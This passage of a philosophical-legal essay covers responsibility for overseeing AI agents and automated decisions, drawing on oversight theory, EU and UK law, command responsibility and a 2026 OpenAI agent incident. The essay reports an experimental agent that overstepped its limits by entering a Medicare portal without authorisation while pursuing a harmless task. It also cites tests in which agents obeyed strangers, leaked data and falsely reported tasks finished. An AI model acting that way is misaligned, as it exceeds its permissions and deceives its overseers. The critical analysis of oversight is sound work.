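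In *Responsibility and Reciprocity*, Duff asks what people owe to those they hold responsible. He thinks a person answers only to someone with the standing to call her to account. On this view, a manager who allowed an officer one minute for each file is badly placed to demand that she explain her errors, but the claimant can still ask her because he did not set the time limit.

### What an institution has to supply

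Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organisation has to set up human oversight deliberately, by choosing the overseers, training them, allowing them time and making clear who does what. They warn that if it does this badly, people get the responsibility for preventing harm without the ability to prevent it.

They also think one overseer is often not enough. They distinguish people who correct single outputs as they appear, people who study the system's performance over weeks and have it redesigned, and people who enforce laws and contracts. The benefits officer does the first kind of work. She cannot work out the system's error rate from single files, and whoever measures that rate never sees this claimant's letter. A good decision requires both the error rate and the letter, so somebody needs a duty to pass information between these people.

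The demand to equip people applies only to institutions that assign responsibility, so an agency could satisfy it by removing the officer and making nobody responsible for wrongful refusals. Institutions must therefore also put someone in charge wherever the possible harm is serious. The agency may still decide that ten minutes of review per file costs too much and tell claimants that no person has reviewed their case, but it may not pay for one minute and advertise that as human review.

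An institution also cannot supply all the information in advance, because some risks become visible only in use, as Reed and colleagues observed of products that interact with one another. The duty therefore has to include finding out how a system behaves and changing the arrangements in response.

### Controlling an agent through its rules

Baum, Kiener and colleagues build an account of control around this continuing duty in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). Their example is the head of a research group who lets an AI agent manage her correspondence. The agent acts dozens of times an hour, sorting messages, drafting replies, arranging meetings and declining minor requests. If she had to approve every action, she might as well do the work herself, but if she only looked at general results from time to time, she could easily miss what matters to her.

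Under one proposal, the person overseeing an automated agent controls it mainly before it acts. She writes a set of instructions, called a normative agenda, that sets out what the agent should achieve, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she compares what the agent did with the agenda and revises the agenda for the next round.

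Suppose that each meeting the agent declined last week was reasonable to decline, but most were with students, who tend to ask at short notice. When its user reviews the week's record, she sees the pattern and realizes that she cares more about supervising students than she had said in her instructions. She adds a rule about meetings with students.

Baum and colleagues think that this routine of setting, inspecting and revising the agenda is how she meets her duty to guard against harm, not merely evidence that she has met it. They then apply Duff's principle from *Answering for Crime* (2007). If the agent sends a confidential manuscript to the wrong person, people should ask whether her rules protected what her position required her to protect, and whether she inspected the agent's work as closely as the risk called for. It is no use asking whether she foresaw or could have stopped that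 message, because she gave up such control when she delegated the work.

She is at fault if her rules were careless or she skipped the inspections. If her rules were good but the system failed to follow them, the provider must answer for the failure. If her rules were good, the system followed them and harm occurred anyway, she is not to blame, but she still owes an explanation under the strict answerability that Kiener defends.

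This fits the tracking claim well. The head of the group has little information and almost no time when the agent sends a particular message, but she has plenty of both when she writes the rules. Under this account, she is responsible for the rules, which she controls.

It is less helpful for the benefits agency, because Baum and colleagues limit it to one person supervising one or more agents and say it needs further work before it can cover institutions. In an agency, one person may write the rules, another may read the records, and a third may have the power to change the system. All three can do their own part properly even if nothing learned from the records reaches the person who can change the system.

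### Whether this control is an illusion

A written agenda and a file of inspection reports look like control even when nobody is in control. Baum and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer that three features of their account help to expose a sham. The agenda has to state reasons, so a bare checklist does not qualify. Inspection means looking for patterns in what the agent did, not just storing records. The person in charge remains answerable whether or not she followed the procedures. Baum and colleagues claim only that these features make an illusion of control identifiable, not that they prevent it.

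Even this modest claim seems too strong. An idle supervisor can sign a thoughtful agenda that a consultant wrote and file reports about patterns she never considered. She and a diligent supervisor are both answerable, so answerability does not help anyone tell them apart. An outsider has to investigate, and Baum and colleagues admit that the people an agent affects may lack the standing and resources to do so.

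Their account requires the agent's behaviour to change when the agenda changes. Anyone with access can check this by altering a rule and observing the result, which is a better test than the ones they offer. Someone can likewise plant a forbidden action in the records and see whether the inspection finds it. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, which can also be measured, regardless of how good the paperwork is.

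Inspection finds common faults well but often misses rare ones. Suppose the agent performs 1,600 actions a week and its supervisor reads 50 of them, chosen at random. If one action in 1,000 leaks something confidential, her weekly sample has about a 5% chance of containing a leak. After ten weeks there have probably been about 16 leaks, and the chance that she has seen none of them is still about 60%. She would notice the bias against students much sooner, because a count of declined meetings reveals it. For rare but serious harms, she needs a barrier that the agent cannot cross, such as a block on sending unpublished work.

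The records may also be wrong. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information and reported tasks as finished when they were not. They conclude that if current systems cannot meet their conditions, people should postpone high-risk uses until the systems can. This is the most important part of their answer because it lets people ask a supervisor why she used an agent that her rules did not bind. Otherwise, she could plead that she had no control over it.

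### When human involvement counts in European law

The EU's AI Act divides oversight duties between two parties. Under Article 14, the provider, which develops a high-risk system, must make effective oversight possible. Under Article 26, the deployer, which uses the system, must appoint competent overseers and give them training, authority and support. An agency that deploys such a system therefore cannot comply without assigning someone to oversee it.

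For the benefits officer, the most serious weakness in the rules is that neither article expressly requires enough time to review each file. A court could decide that "support" includes time, but an agency that trained its officers well and then gave them a minute for each file could argue that it had complied.

The Act's rules for the uses it lists as high-risk, which include deciding who receives public benefits, do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

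Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Under guidelines from the European data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid the article through token human involvement, such as having an employee click "approve". The guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

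The benefits officer has the authority, but she lacks the competence to judge medical assessments and cannot consider all the data in one minute. Under the guidelines, her refusals probably count as solely automated, even though her name is on every letter.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to companies that do not make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it outlined its method, withheld the details as a trade secret, and said that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, since the lender would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score and could not explain it. The judgment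 places a duty to explain on the company that has the information.

"Draws strongly" is vague, and counting how often people overturn a system's decisions does not make it precise. If two in every thousand refusals are wrong, an officer who overturns only one in a thousand may be catching half of the errors, while an officer who overturns fifty appears more independent but is wrong at least 48 times. Checking whether an officer's involvement is real requires looking at which refusals she overturns.

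### Drivers and commanders

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relieves people of the duty to supervise a self-driving car, whereas the AI Act tries to make people better at supervising AI systems. A car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to intervene. While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. A company must take responsibility for the system's driving before the government authorises it, and commits an offence if it hides safety information from the authorities.

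If the car needs the person to take over, it must warn her and give her time to prepare. She keeps her immunity until that time runs out or she takes control. If she doesn't respond, the car must still handle the situation safely. The safety driver in Tempe would not have had this protection, because Uber's test car depended on her watching the road.

The Act matches responsibility to control by abolishing a role that people perform badly, which is sounder than telling them to concentrate harder. But a driver loses her immunity as soon as she takes over, while her ability to control the car returns gradually. The drivers in Merat and colleagues' experiment did not steer steadily immediately after taking over. Courts could allow for this when they judge how a driver drove. The government has planned to have the full scheme operating in the second half of 2027.

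Unlike drivers, commanders have to keep informed about others as part of their job. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes a military commander criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control. The rule applies if he knew or, in the circumstances, "should have known" of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power. Civilian superiors are responsible only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The stricter rule for military commanders makes sense if they have a prior duty to set up reports on what their troops are doing.

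The requirement of effective control addresses an older injustice. In 1945, an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control troops who committed atrocities in the Philippines. The US Supreme Court let the sentence stand. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that American forces had done everything they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and control, and that he was then condemned for lacking them.

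The same requirement can be too lenient on commanders. In 2018, the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, by three votes to two. His troops had murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic. The majority reasoned in part that the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate his troops from abroad. That is a fair point about what he could do once they were there, but a commander who sends troops where he cannot supervise them has contributed to his own lack of control.

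Article 28 requires a commander to prevent his forces' crimes if he can. If he learns of them too late, he has to punish or report them, and he can be guilty of failing to do so even if he could not have prevented them. This structure is instructive for autonomous weapons, but the article does not solve the problem they pose, because it concerns crimes that a commander's forces commit, and a machine commits no crimes.

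### How institutions avoid their duties

An institution can meet most of these requirements on paper by giving officers a two-hour course, writing "authority to override" into their contracts and putting a "reject" button on the screen. Regulators who read only documents will approve. But the institution's computer already records how long each officer spends on each file, and the institution could plant a few wrong refusals in the queue to see how many each officer catches. Such evidence is easy to collect, so an institution that does not collect it should have to explain why.

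Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe a more deliberate evasion in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). An institution launders its agency if it hands a decision to a technology and then lets the technology stop people from demanding an account of the results. One of their subjects is the algorithmic evaluation of teachers. Houston's school district rated teachers with a program that used pupils' test results and a formula its owner kept secret. Teachers could lose their jobs over scores that neither they nor the district could check. In 2017, a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial, and the district settled. The Dutch tax authority tried something similar when it blamed its fraud-scoring model.

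In agency laundering, unlike in a responsibility gap, someone is responsible but obscures it. This is still awkward for the claim that responsibility should follow foresight, competence and control, because the launderer appeals to the same criteria, saying it neither knew nor controlled what the system would do. The reply is that the launderer controlled the decision to delegate and could have rejected a system it would not be able to explain. An agency that tests its system, publishes the error rate and explains its refusals is not laundering, because it still accounts for the work it delegates.

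A more serious objection is that responsibility under the tracking claim depends on people's roles, and institutions design those roles. In the benefits case, the developer, the manager and the officer each lacked knowledge that one of the others had. If all three are excused for this reason, institutions benefit from keeping knowledge and control apart.

In the Robodebt scheme, officials kept knowledge unofficial by treating legal advice that never got past a draft as though it settled nothing. At a hearing that The Mandarin reported in *Like a child putting it hands over its eyes*, Catherine Holmes told a departmental lawyer, "even if it's in draft form, it's legal advice".

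Defenders of the view that responsibility follows foresight, competence and control can answer the objection by applying that view to whoever divided the roles. That person controlled the division and could usually foresee that an officer who lacked time or didn't know the system's error rate would miss mistakes. She is therefore responsible for the arrangement, even if she knew nothing about any claimant. This answer fails when the arrangement grew out of several contracts and reorganisations over the years and nobody designed it.

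British banking law shows one way to deal with that. After the financial crisis, regulators found it hard to discipline senior bankers, who could say that a failure lay outside their job. Since 2016, each senior manager has needed a written statement of her responsibilities, and each bank has needed to draw up a map showing that someone is responsible for every part of its management. If the bank breaks the rules in her area, the regulator can penalise her for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the plan before the rules took effect, so the regulator has to prove that they did not.

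A similar map for the benefits agency would name one person who has to know both the error rate and the quota. She could no longer plead that nobody had told her, because finding out would be her job. The bank rules are also consistent with the tracking claim, because they do not blame a manager who took reasonable steps. However, a bank may give the title to someone who lacks the power that should go with it, making that manager a moral crumple zone who takes the blame for failures she had little power to prevent.

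### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The website belongs to Services Australia, which ran Robodebt when it was called the Department of Human Services. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out a fairly exact chronology based on documents that a minister later gave to parliament.

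| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
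| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |

The agent's harmless task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. It had trouble getting the figures and then took steps that nobody had authorised, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI says it did not intend those steps and has found no evidence that the agent saw any patient's records.

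OpenAI's lack of intention rules out deliberate hacking, but not carelessness. OpenAI knew that the model was experimental and was running without the full safeguards of its public products, as IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports. Nobody could have predicted that a question about skin medicines would lead the model into the Medicare portal, but OpenAI only needed to foresee that such a model might break into some website to finish a task. Whether it should have expected this in June depends largely on how its models had behaved in earlier tests.

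The company's control is easier to establish, since it chose what the agent could reach and who monitored it. It has since restricted the agents' network access, and Kwon told the hearing that an alarm now sounds if a model in training misuses the internet, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. These changes show that precautions were possible, but not that OpenAI was careless to lack them. For much the same reason, American courts refuse to treat later repairs as proof of negligence.

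OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for 54 days. It found the breach only because its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, led it to review older training and evaluation runs. There were billions of these runs, so some delay is understandable. But on Baum and colleagues' view, whoever sets an agent to work has a duty to inspect what it has done. A company that runs more agents than it can inspect is in the same position as an officer whose manager sends her more files than she can read, except that the company can reduce the number itself.

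Responsibility for the response is a separate and much simpler matter. OpenAI had the information by 12 August, and telling Services Australia required neither foresight nor unusual skill, but the company took another 29 days to send the email. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but conceded that it should have told those affected much sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

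His reason has some merit, because an early warning can be wrong and cause needless alarm, but waiting did not make this warning accurate. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence of access to credentials, whereas the company's statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. Meanwhile, Services Australia could not protect a portal it did not know was weak, and Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach by itself.

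Kwon also said that staff had seen the incident as a technical matter and so looked for technical contacts, which he called "not good enough". The company had been working out its own standard for voluntary disclosure. Under Duff's principle, one might ask whether anyone at OpenAI had a duty to tell the government. Such a duty doesn't require a job description, because a person who discovers that she has damaged a stranger's property ought to tell him. A rule stating who must report, to whom and by when would still make it much easier to say who is at fault for a delay. Australia's government is considering mandatory reporting, and OpenAI has said that it would welcome it.

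Services Australia is also responsible. It ran a portal that would carry out a stranger's instructions without a password, and it checked its inbox for security warnings once a day. The nine days before the Prime Minister's office heard of the breach are easier to excuse than OpenAI's 29, because they included a weekend and several days of checking that the weakness was real. Services Australia's failures don't make OpenAI less responsible, since blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them.

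In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised both for its models' unauthorised access to government websites and for a response it said it should have handled better. Even if an investigation found that no reasonable company would have foreseen the breach in June, OpenAI would still be at fault for keeping it to itself from August to September, just as a commander who could not have prevented a crime must still report it.
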